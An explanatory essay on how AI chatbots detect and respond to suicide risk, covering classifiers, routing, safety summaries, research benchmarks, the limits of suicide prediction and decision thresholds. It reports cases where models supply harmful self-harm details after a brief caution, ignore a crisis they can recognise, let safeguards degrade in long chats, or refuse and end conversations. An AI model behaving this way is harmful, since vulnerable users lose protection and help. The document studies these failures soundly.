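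A separate classifier may scan the same text, but only to label what it finds, for example as possible suicide risk. Other software then acts on the label by showing Dana a helpline banner, handing her message to a different model or sending the conversation to a human reviewer. Because the classifier works separately from the chat model, it can detect signs that the chat model misses. The banner and the chat model's reply can also look odd together, for example when the reply is a cheerful list of animal shelters.

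### Banners, routing and human review

In an undated post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When the model flags either, the user sees a banner. Some novelists will therefore see a banner they don't need, but it will also reach a user who has turned her own thoughts into a short story.

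Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes the current banner. The banner offers local helplines from a directory that the organisation ThroughLine maintains, and a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan in about five minutes. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives anything from the chat. Users can dismiss the banner, and Anthropic writes that it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone. Once a user has seen the banner, it does not appear again for about two hours, which spares people repeated interruptions. Dana sends all five of her messages within half an hour, so if the first one triggered the banner, the request about the dog could not trigger it again, and any further response would have to come from Claude itself.

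OpenAI also uses detection to change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* reports that OpenAI chose these models because it considers them more consistent and harder to manipulate. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025) that the router decides separately for each message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. The Decoder pointed out that the trigger had grown from "acute distress" to any sensitive or emotional topic, so someone grieving for a parent might be switched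 too. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default model since then, and the router may have changed with it.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company automatically blocks ChatGPT replies that its classifiers identify as violating the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users.

Human reviewers have had a narrower role. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations to a small team when a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and the team could refer imminent threats to the police. To protect users' privacy, the company did not refer self-harm cases. Reviewers now also assess suicide risk for some users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that automated systems and trained reviewers are both involved before the company alerts a user's trusted contact.

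### Why a single message misleads

Researchers disagree about whether one remark is enough evidence of suicidal ideation. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) lists a sentence almost identical to Dana's first message as an example of suicidal ideation, with no other evidence required. The labelling rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, require more evidence. "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" counts as distress about circumstances if nothing else suggests a wish to die. A passive remark, such as wishing not to wake up, counts as suicidal ideation when it occurs with indirect signs, which the labeller has to weigh together and in context.

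The second approach suits Dana's conversation better, because the request about the dog means little without her first message. But the rules also allow a label of "no suicidal ideation" when a user has protective factors and explicitly denies thoughts about death. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a clinician would still ask whether the thoughts come and go. Dana's "Forget it, I'm fine" would not meet the rule, because it doesn't explicitly deny thoughts about death.

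Most existing datasets on suicide risk consist of isolated social network posts, not conversations. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test dataset of Chinese group chats, was created in response. A classifier trained only on isolated posts can't learn that a joke can soften a serious remark, or that a later message can take it back.

Context can also make a request less worrying, as it would if Dana had mentioned her new landlord's ban on pets before anything else.

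### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A longer conversation gives a model more evidence, but it can also make the model's safeguards less reliable. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company also said that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

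Anthropic has published figures for its own models in three kinds of test. The first uses single messages that clearly indicate risk. The second uses conversations of several turns, and graders check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. In the third, Claude continues real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, in which an older Claude model sometimes responded badly. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

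| Model | Single messages, clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models look equally safe in the first column alone. The third column suggests a possible cause of the problem. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, so a conversation that has started to go wrong tends to continue that way. Opus 4.5 was much better than its predecessor at changing course.

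The three tests use different scenarios and standards, so length alone can't explain the gaps between the columns. Anthropic also ran them without the standing instructions that Claude normally gets on Claude.ai, and the scores don't include any effect of the banner. The models tested are older ones, and Anthropic has since released others, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The accompanying results concern people asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Such a request is dangerous however the conversation began, so a model can recognise it without remembering much of what came before. Dana's request about the dog is harder to recognise as a sign of risk because it is harmless in itself.

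### What OpenAI's safety summaries record

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry some of that information from one conversation to another.

A safety summary is a short factual note about something relevant to safety that a user said earlier. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes it. OpenAI intends the notes for rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary replies. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but has not published how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note,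 how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

Suppose Dana writes "Forget it, I'm fine," closes the chat, and asks about the dog in a new one two days later. If ChatGPT can't see the earlier conversation, it has no reason to treat her question as anything but routine. A note that she had recently described herself as a burden could lead it to ask why the dog has to go.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations in which the risk became clearer over time. In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the increases were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

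These are relative gains on the company's own tests, and the post does not give the scores before or after. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses, or from 60% to 90%. Since no score can exceed 100%, the score before a 50% gain was at most about 67%. So before the update, at least a third of the responses in the long suicide and self-harm conversations were not what OpenAI intended. For the 39% gain, the earlier score was at most 72%. OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the failure rate in everyday use was probably much lower, but how well ChatGPT handles the hard cases now is still unknown.

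The company also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a note that leaves out a "lol" or attributes a friend's troubles to the user could mislead ChatGPT without the user knowing that the note exists. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and replies written without them.

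### Remembering distress between chats

Users cannot switch off ChatGPT's safety summaries by turning off its memory. OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety features may still use limited information from earlier conversations when memory and personalisation are off. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat does not appear in the user's history unless she saves it. OpenAI says users can remove an ordinary memory by deleting it along with the chat and any other source it came from, although logs of deleted memories may remain for up to 30 days. Neither the announcement of the safety summaries nor the page on temporary chats mentions a way to read, correct or delete a summary.

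This matters because the summaries contain extremely private information. Someone may choose a temporary chat to write about suicide so that the subject will not come up again. People who hide suicidal thoughts from others may also say less to a chatbot if they learn that it keeps a record. It is unknown whether the summaries have had this effect, but if they do, ChatGPT would miss the signs they are supposed to preserve.

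Forgetting earlier chats has drawbacks too. The system can miss risk when a person's signals are spread over several days, and its safeguards become easy to avoid, deliberately or not, because opening a new chat removes every earlier sign of risk. If a user has just told a chatbot that she wants to die and then asks a dangerous question in a new chat, the answer should not ignore what she said.

It is harder to decide how long to keep a note. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so a note about last month's despair may not reflect how the user feels today, which is a reason to keep it only briefly. But past attempts are among the strongest predictors of later ones, and that information stays relevant for years. It could also do the most damage if it leaked or reached an employer or insurer.

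A brief note seems justified as long as it only makes ChatGPT's replies more careful. If the note is out of date, the worst likely result is an unnecessary question. The case is weaker if the company keeps notes for longer or uses them to decide whether to contact someone, since an error would then have consequences outside the chat. Letting users see the notes would help in either case. Dana could correct a mistaken one, and she would know why the chatbot had asked about her dog.

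### Indirect and local language

Remembering earlier messages does not help if the system failed to recognise the first sign of risk. People often refer to suicide through slang and allusions that vary from place to place and change quickly. In Singapore, for example, some young people write "sewer slide" because it sounds like "suicide". Singaporean posts from 2020 often mention "CB", short for "circuit breaker", the name for that year's stay-at-home order. A system that doesn't know the abbreviation may miss why the writer is isolated.

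In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,003 such indirect messages, mostly from sources in Singapore. They kept some forum posts nearly as written and had AI models rewrite other texts as searches, answers to a screening form or opening messages to a support chatbot. They gave 2,001 of the messages to five general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.6 Terra, and used three other models to judge the replies.

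Replies offered sympathy or acknowledged the person's feelings in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases that called for it, but they asked a question to find out more in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that called for one. The experts who helped design the test had stressed that questions are important when a single message leaves the situation unclear. A model can reply warmly when Dana writes "everyone would be better off without me" without finding out whether Dana is thinking of suicide.

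However, the standard the judges applied is uncertain. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians had each labelled the same 30 messages with what the writer meant and how to respond. Within each group, any two people agreed on only about half of the labels that either had used. Tan and colleagues therefore built an automated profile to imitate each of the six people and scored the same replies against each profile. The share of GPT 5.6 Terra's replies that fully met the standard ranged from 64.8% to 90.5%, depending on which peer-support worker's profile they used.

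No practitioner rated the replies directly. Two of the researchers checked samples of the rewritten messages and found that about one in ten had not preserved the seriousness of the original. The results are a reason to check whether models ask enough questions, but they can't show how often a model misses someone in danger. The models were also tested without the classifiers and banners that a finished product may add.

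### When recognition does not change the reply

A model may be able to recognise a crisis and still answer as if there were none. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found this when they tested how five models handle messages that may indicate a crisis. They used a random sample of 2,046 messages from about 239,000 user texts they had collected from 12 public datasets. One of the models, gpt-4o-mini, sorted the sample into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation and self-harm without suicidal intent, or "no crisis", which made up about 60% of the messages. On a smaller sample, it had agreed with four human experts slightly more than they agreed with one another.

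Each of the five models then answered every message three times, without seeing the label. gpt-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience helped write. Most answers scored well. The table shows the percentage that received the lowest score in the two categories where the models did worst overall.

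| Model | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| llama-4-scout | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The failures often came when the user asked for information instead of describing a feeling. Models treated some of these requests as neutral factual queries, and grok-4-fast in particular tended to add a brief caution and then supply the harmful details anyway. In another case, gpt-4o-mini mistook a message about saying goodbye for one about leaving a job and replied with a cheerful checklist. The same model had labelled that message as suicidal ideation when the researchers asked it to classify it.

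That case shows unusually clearly that a model can recognise a risk without acting on it. The model could identify the danger when its instructions told it to look for a crisis and listed the categories, but it did not apply that ability when simply answering a user. The evidence is less direct for deepseek-v3.2 and grok-4-fast, because the researchers did not test how well these two models could label messages.

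Another limit of the study is that one of the five models under test also did the labelling and scoring. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's in 84% of cases, while two human raters were that close to each other in 95%. The models were current in 2025, and several were small, cheap versions. Each model saw only one block of text, with no earlier conversation, so the results do not show how it would have answered with more context.

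Giving the classifier's label to the chat model may not make its replies safer. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested something similar on eight models, using posts from three collections of social media messages about suicide and self-harm. Another model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving wrong information. For posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the labels named themes that a classifier had found, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. Adding these labels made the models that had refused most often more willing to answer, but the answers were not safer. The share of replies with at least one fault rose for four of the eight models, from 39.4% to 56.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and did not fall significantly for any.

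The effects were mixed on the other two collections, where posts were labelled only as concerning self-harm. Gemma-3-27B overlooked the distress in posts from X about half as often when given the label, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these replies recommended unreliable or irrelevant sources of support, or urged people to seek a level of help their situation did not call for.

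Instructions on how to respond worked much better than labels. Goel and colleagues wrote a protocol with clinicians that told the models how to acknowledge what the person had said, check whether they were safe and help them find support. Even without the labels, it significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. This result also relies on an AI judge and single posts, but it suggests that a company may gain little from detecting risk accurately and passing the finding to its chat model unless it also tells the model how to respond.

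## Choosing an action when the risk is uncertain

Before a company can tell its chat model how to respond to a sign of risk, it has to decide how strong the sign must be to justify each response. A flag on a user's conversation might justify asking her a question but not messaging her sister, and something she writes later might justify the message. The decision depends on how likely she is to be in danger and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

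### How poorly suicide can be predicted

Researchers have tried to predict suicide since at least the 1950s, with discouraging results. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews the main attempts. Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies that followed people over time and found that no single type of risk factor predicted suicide or suicide attempts much better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in fifty years.

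Clinicians rarely rely on one factor, so an analysis by Large and colleagues is a fairer test. It covered 37 studies that combined several factors to sort psychiatric patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the low-risk patients. The label was informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had been labelled low-risk. Clinicians' own forecasts were no better. In a third analysis, they had judged 70% of the patients who later injured themselves not to be at risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) point out in *Pokorny's complaint* that Alex Pokorny found much the same in 1983, when 96.3% of his high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group.

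*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and concluded that machine learning models were no better than older questionnaires and should not decide who gets treatment. Many researchers had hoped the models would do better because they can search millions of health records for patterns. In studies of whole groups of patients, the models identified 45% of the people who died by suicide and correctly cleared 95% of those who did not. Only about 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide. Some studies of self-harm reported much better results, but many of those compared roughly equal numbers of patients who had and had not harmed themselves, which makes self-harm look more common than it is. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk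 of bias.

The main obstacle is that suicide is rare. The table uses Spittal and colleagues' figures to show how the same test would perform in four situations. The test is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to harm themselves or die as someone who does not, which is slightly better than the models in the review.

| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Share of flagged people who are real cases |
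|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

The users of a general-purpose chatbot are much closer to the first row than to the last. Accuracy is also a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites a review in which most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but no more than 1% of their positive predictions were correct. In the general population, a model that never flagged anyone would be right 99.99% of the time.

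Most of the figures above cover months or years, but a clinician also needs to know the risk tonight. Fewer people die in a shorter period, so a larger share of the alarms are false. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. They calculated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day, though the last figure is a rough estimate. The phone surveys that predicted 75% of suicide attempts a week ahead don't disprove this, because they covered people already known to be at high risk and the 75% doesn't measure false alarms.

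England's guideline on self-harm (NICE NG225, 2022) tells clinicians to assess what each patient needs. They should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk, either to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, the guideline still expects a "risk formulation" based on much the same information as the old tools, which may be one reason clinicians still make these predictions.

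Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, dispute the claim that prediction is useless. They object that critics treat every tool as if it sorted people into two groups. OxSATS, which Fazel helped develop, gives each patient who has come to hospital after self-harm a probability of suicide within twelve months. Clinicians can then compare this probability with a threshold suited to the action they are considering. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that if being flagged does a person little harm, it may not matter that most flags are wrong.

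*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated such thresholds for the United States. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls would be worth the money if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients were going to attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs about eleven times as much but prevents more attempts, and its threshold is 1.7%. These thresholds are low partly because the only losses the model counts from a false alarm are money and some of the patient's time.

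Spittal and colleagues reply that if help depends on a model that misses more than half of the real cases, most of the people who need help won't get it. This is a good argument against requiring the model to flag people before they get help that is easy to give and harmless. A chatbot can be kind to everyone, but it needs a threshold for any action that could hurt the user if the suspicion is wrong.

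### Deriving the threshold

Doctors have used such thresholds for decades, following work by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Suppose that *p* is the probability that Dana is in a suicidal crisis. If a chatbot acts and she is in crisis, the action averts an amount of harm *b*. If it acts and she is not, the action does an amount of harm *c*. On average, acting gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it is better than doing nothing when

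*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*).

When *c* is small compared with *b*, the threshold is low. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

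Only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters, not the units. This ratio is the number of needless actions someone would accept for the sake of one that was needed. A person who would accept nine needless phone calls to make one that helps has a threshold of one in ten.

Both quantities are easy to get wrong. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) define *b* as a net benefit, so it must subtract the harm an action does even to people who need it. Strangers arriving at the door may frighten a woman who is in crisis as much as one who is not. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the benefit. In Dana's case, *p* is the probability that she is in crisis now, and *b* already takes into account that most crises pass without a death. If *p* were the probability that she will die, the small chance of death would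 count twice, and almost no action would seem worth taking.

### Dana's case in numbers

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 0.2% of users are in crisis when they write, meaning that they are seriously considering suicide and could come to harm without help. A classifier catches 90% of these crises and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags Dana's conversation when she asks about a new home for her dog.

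Among 100,000 users, 200 are in crisis and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also flags 1,996 of the other 99,800. So 180 of the 2,176 flagged users, or 8.3%, are in crisis. A flagged user is about forty times as likely to be in crisis as the average user, but any given flag is still probably a false alarm.

The next table gives invented costs and benefits for three actions.

| Action | Harm if needless (*c*) | Harm averted if needed (*b*) | Needless actions accepted for one that is needed | Threshold |
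|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana about suicide | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Alert a contact | 50 | 300 | 6 | 14% |
| Call emergency services | 300 | 600 | 2 | 33% |

At 8.3% the chatbot should ask Dana whether she is thinking of suicide and do no more yet.

Her answer changes the probability by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of people in crisis who would give that answer divided by the share of other people who would. This ratio multiplies the odds, which are about 1 to 11 at a probability of 8.3%. If Dana says that she intends to kill herself and has a plan, and this answer has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds become 20 to 11 and the probability rises to about 64%, above all three thresholds. If she writes "Forget it, I'm fine" and this has a ratio of 0.5, the odds become 0.5 to 11 and the probability falls to about 4%. The denial halves the odds, but the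 probability is still above the threshold for asking, so a second, gentle question is reasonable.

Each threshold is the risk at which an action becomes better than doing nothing. When the risk is above several thresholds, the most drastic action isn't always the best. With these numbers, alerting a contact is better than doing nothing once the risk reaches 14%, but it is better than just asking only from about 20%. Calling emergency services is better than alerting a contact only from about 45%, so at 64% it is still the best of the three.

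The ratio of 20 may be too high. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reports meta-analyses in which suicidal thoughts were only weakly associated with later suicide. Among patients with mood disorders, the odds of suicide were about 1.5 times as high for those with such thoughts, and chance could explain the difference. Many of the deaths in those studies came much later, and a stated plan is stronger evidence about tonight than a thought is. But if the ratio were 3, Dana's disclosure would raise the probability only to 21%, which is high enough to justify alerting a contact but not calling emergency services.

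The result is just as sensitive to how common crises are. If only 0.02% of users were in crisis, the same flag would mean a 0.9% probability of crisis, just below the threshold for even asking the question. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of users in crisis. OpenAI's 0.15% is close to the invented 0.2%, but it counts users with explicit signs of planning or intent over a whole week.

### When the costs change

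People who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. The table below keeps the 8.3% and 64% fixed and changes only the harms and benefits.

| Action and circumstances | *c* | *b* | Threshold | Justified after the flag (8.3%)? | Justified after disclosure (64%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, and the question makes users less willing to confide | 10 | 100 | 9% | No | Yes |
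| Alert a contact whom Dana chose for this purpose | 10 | 300 | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Alert a contact whom Dana is afraid of | 400 | 100 | 80% | No | No |
| Call emergency services, with half the protective effect | 300 | 150 | 67% | No | No |

The contact rows show why the same alert can be sensible for one user and dangerous for another. If Dana has named her sister in advance and told her what to expect, a mistaken message may lead to an awkward phone call between them. If the only contact on file is a violent partner, even a disclosed plan would not justify an alert by this calculation.

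In the last row, emergency services still cause 300 units of harm by arriving but prevent 450 instead of 900, so the net benefit falls from 600 to 150. Ross and colleagues used trials to estimate that follow-up calls reduce suicide attempts by about 17% and therapy by about 53%. A company that wants to alert someone because of a chat would have to guess how well the alert would work.

The calculation should also include the person's own feelings. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of a treatment by the weight the patient gives it. If Dana dreads a visit from emergency services twice as much as the original numbers assume, the threshold for calling them doubles to 67%. The formula can't determine whether her dread or someone else's judgement should set that weight, because that is an ethical question.

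### What a question is worth

A question can be useful even when most people who hear it are fine, because the answers help separate users who need different things. If 83 of 1,000 flagged users like Dana are in crisis, and disclosure and denial are the only possible answers, likelihood ratios of 20 for disclosure and 0.5 for denial mean that about half of the people in crisis disclose a plan when asked. About 2.6% of the other 917 also disclose one, perhaps because they are being sarcastic or testing the software. The result is 42 true disclosures and 24 false ones.

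Calling emergency services for all 1,000 would avert 49,800 units of harm and cause 275,100. Calling for nobody would do neither. Asking first and calling only for the 66 who disclose would avert 25,200 and cause 7,200, a net gain of 18,000. The needless questions would cause only 917 units of harm. The net gain is in addition to any good that being asked does a person, so to avoid double counting, the 100 units credited to asking in the earlier table must exclude the effects of any call that follows from the answer.

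The other 41 people in crisis say that they are fine. This assumption is reasonable, since Teismann and colleagues report that about 50% to 60% of suicidal people do not tell others. A chatbot that treats every denial as final would miss half of the people it is meant to identify.

A question is useful as evidence only if some answer to it would change what happens next. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this idea to medical tests, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. A test makes sense only between them, where the result could change the decision. If a company shows the same banner whatever Dana replies, her reply is useless as evidence, although she may still be glad that somebody asked.

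People also give answers between yes and no, as Youthline's clients did when they said "maybe" or "not yet." Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that doctors will test too rarely if they treat a test with graded results as simply positive or negative. By the same reasoning, a company that programs its chatbot to detect only "yes" will underestimate the value of asking.

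### When asking takes too long

Asking Dana a question when the probability is 8.3% delays nothing, because no drastic action would be justified yet. But suppose she has disclosed a plan, and the chatbot asks whether she is sure. If she now says she is fine, a likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability from 64% to 47%, which is still high enough to call emergency services. Neither answer would change the decision, so asking would only delay the call.

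Even a question that always revealed the truth could only prevent needless calls, which at a probability of 64% would save an average of 107 units per user. The call averts an average of 386 units, so if waiting for the answer makes the call more than 28% less effective, it is better not to wait. At a probability of 90%, this threshold is about 6%.

Delays of this kind are realistic. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that the step from thinking about suicide to acting often takes days or hours, and some survivors report that it took less than ten minutes. When a user writes that she has already hurt herself badly, a chatbot should urge her to get emergency help immediately and ask about her intentions later. Adam Raine's "lol" about a serious injury gave reason to doubt how he felt, but not whether he needed medical attention.

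A chatbot can often give a user the number of a crisis line and ask about their thoughts in the same message, so it does not have to choose between the two. It has to choose mainly when an action is hard to undo, such as bringing in another person.

### Disputed costs

*b* and *c* are the least well-founded numbers in the calculation. Even in ordinary medicine, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no agreed way to set the threshold for treatment, which varies with the severity of the illness and the weight that doctors and patients give to each risk. Setting a threshold is harder for suicide because a death cannot be undone, and it is doubtful whether any number of humiliating visits is as bad as a death. Someone who thinks no number is as bad will want a threshold close to zero, but will then have to defend sending strangers to the homes of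 thousands of people who were only tired.

If the chance of a real crisis is 8.3%, an action is justified when it would prevent more than about eleven times as much harm in a real crisis as it would cause in a false alarm. A single considerate question very likely passes this test, so a company can be fairly confident about asking one without settling how to value a death. An unexpected call to emergency services may well fail the test. After Dana has disclosed a plan, the threshold falls from about eleven times to a little more than half.

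Some clinicians would drop the probabilities. Teismann and colleagues describe an approach that bases the response on how severe a person's suicidal thoughts and plans are now, without trying to forecast what she will do. It rests on a precautionary principle that doing nothing is unacceptable when a threat to life is plausible and serious but nobody can measure it. A mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with assessments of severity and need, and the number of people returning after a suicide attempt was 35% lower, although that doesn't prove the change was the cause.

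This approach suits a chatbot in one respect, since a chatbot can read what Dana writes but cannot know what she will do later. But Teismann and colleagues concede that most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near term either, and that hospitalising people against their will on severity alone raises the same ethical problems. Someone still has to decide how severe a case must be to justify each action, which also sets a threshold, but one without a number that others could check.

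Saltz and Leibowicz point out that an AI may do harm by cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis. A company therefore has to weigh *c* and *b* for ending the chat too, and can't treat it as the safe default when it is unsure.

### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each sign adds new information. Suppose the classifier flagged Dana's conversation because it combined the request about her dog with her remark about being better off gone. If an engineer then counted the request again, with a ratio of 5, the probability would rise from 8.3% to 31%, more than enough to alert a contact, although Dana has written nothing more. A company can make the same mistake by treating one classifier's flag as confirmation of another's when both were trained on similar data.

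Denials have the opposite problem, because counting each one as new evidence can make the risk look too low. If the chatbot halved the odds after each "I'm fine", four of them would bring its estimate of Dana's risk down to about 0.6%, and it would stop asking. But a woman who is afraid of being sent to hospital will give the same answer every time, so her fourth denial adds almost no information to the first. Rudd and Bryan list other reasons why patients hold back, including shame, a wish to stay in control and difficulty in understanding their own feelings. They suggest asking instead whether the patient's problems feel unsolvable or her emotional pain unbearable, because the answers can reveal risk even when she denies suicidal thoughts. A chatbot would probably learn more by asking one different question than by asking the same question three times.

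Asking questions may also change what users disclose. Dana may not mind being asked once, but if the chatbot asks every time she complains about work, she may learn which phrases prompt the question and stop using them. The cost of 1 for a needless question doesn't include this effect. Suppose that only a quarter of people in crisis disclosed a plan, instead of half. The chatbot would identify half as many of them, and the probability that Dana is in crisis after a denial would be 6.5% instead of 4%. How strongly chatbot users react this way is unknown.

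### One rule for millions of users

A clinician who calls an ambulance is deciding about one patient, but a company that sets a threshold is deciding for everyone who will cross it. With the invented numbers, a rule applied to 10 million users would flag about 218,000 of them, nearly 200,000 wrongly. If the chatbot asked all the flagged users about suicide and emergency services received a call for each one who disclosed a plan, they would receive about 9,200 calls for people in crisis and 5,100 for people who were not. Nearly 10,800 people in crisis would get no call, because the classifier missed them or they said they were fine.

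At that scale, *b* and *c* are no longer fixed. Crews who answer 5,100 needless calls arrive later at the others, so each call averts less harm than it would on its own. News of a few frightening visits could discourage people who have never been flagged from writing honestly. The mistakes also fall unevenly, because a classifier that misinterprets one town's slang will keep making the same mistake with everybody there until someone corrects it, whereas different clinicians misjudge different patients.

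One advantage of a policy over a single judgement is that a company can measure its results and change it. The company could ask users whether the question was welcome, or compare two versions of the wording. Checking the threshold is harder, because the company would need to know how many of the people it flagged were in crisis and what happened to them afterwards, and most of them close the chat.

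## When overriding a person's stated wishes is justified

Dana has told the chatbot to forget what she wrote. Even if a message to her sister would on average do more good than harm, it would go against the wishes of an adult who says she is fine. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without her consent, for her own good. Few reject it in every case, and they mostly disagree about what has to be wrong with a choice before others may interfere.

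### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's line

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes an officer who sees a man about to cross a bridge that the officer knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn the man, the officer may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

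But Mill argues that if harm is possible rather than certain, only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so the officer should warn him and let him go. The exceptions are children, delirious people and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking properly.

A suicidal person may know exactly what will happen to her, so an onlooker cannot justify stopping her by saying that she has overlooked the danger. Mill's exception for people in a state of "absorption" fits her better, because it sounds much like the narrowing of attention that Teismann and colleagues describe just before an attempt. But an onlooker can rarely tell whether she is in that state.

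Joel Feinberg developed Mill's idea into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that preventing harm to the person herself is a good reason for a criminal law if and only if her choice is less than substantially voluntary. This view is called soft paternalism, while hard paternalism also allows interference with an informed, voluntary and competent choice.

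The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines soft paternalism to include interfering with a person to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. For example, a soft paternalist who stops a man from crossing a bridge with rotten planks tells him about the planks, then lets him cross if he still wants to.

*Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) compares Feinberg's way of drawing the line between soft and hard paternalism with several others. The line is difficult to draw partly because voluntariness comes in degrees. Someone who is exhausted, lonely or slightly drunk chooses less freely than she otherwise might. If that is enough to make her choice involuntary, soft paternalism will permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

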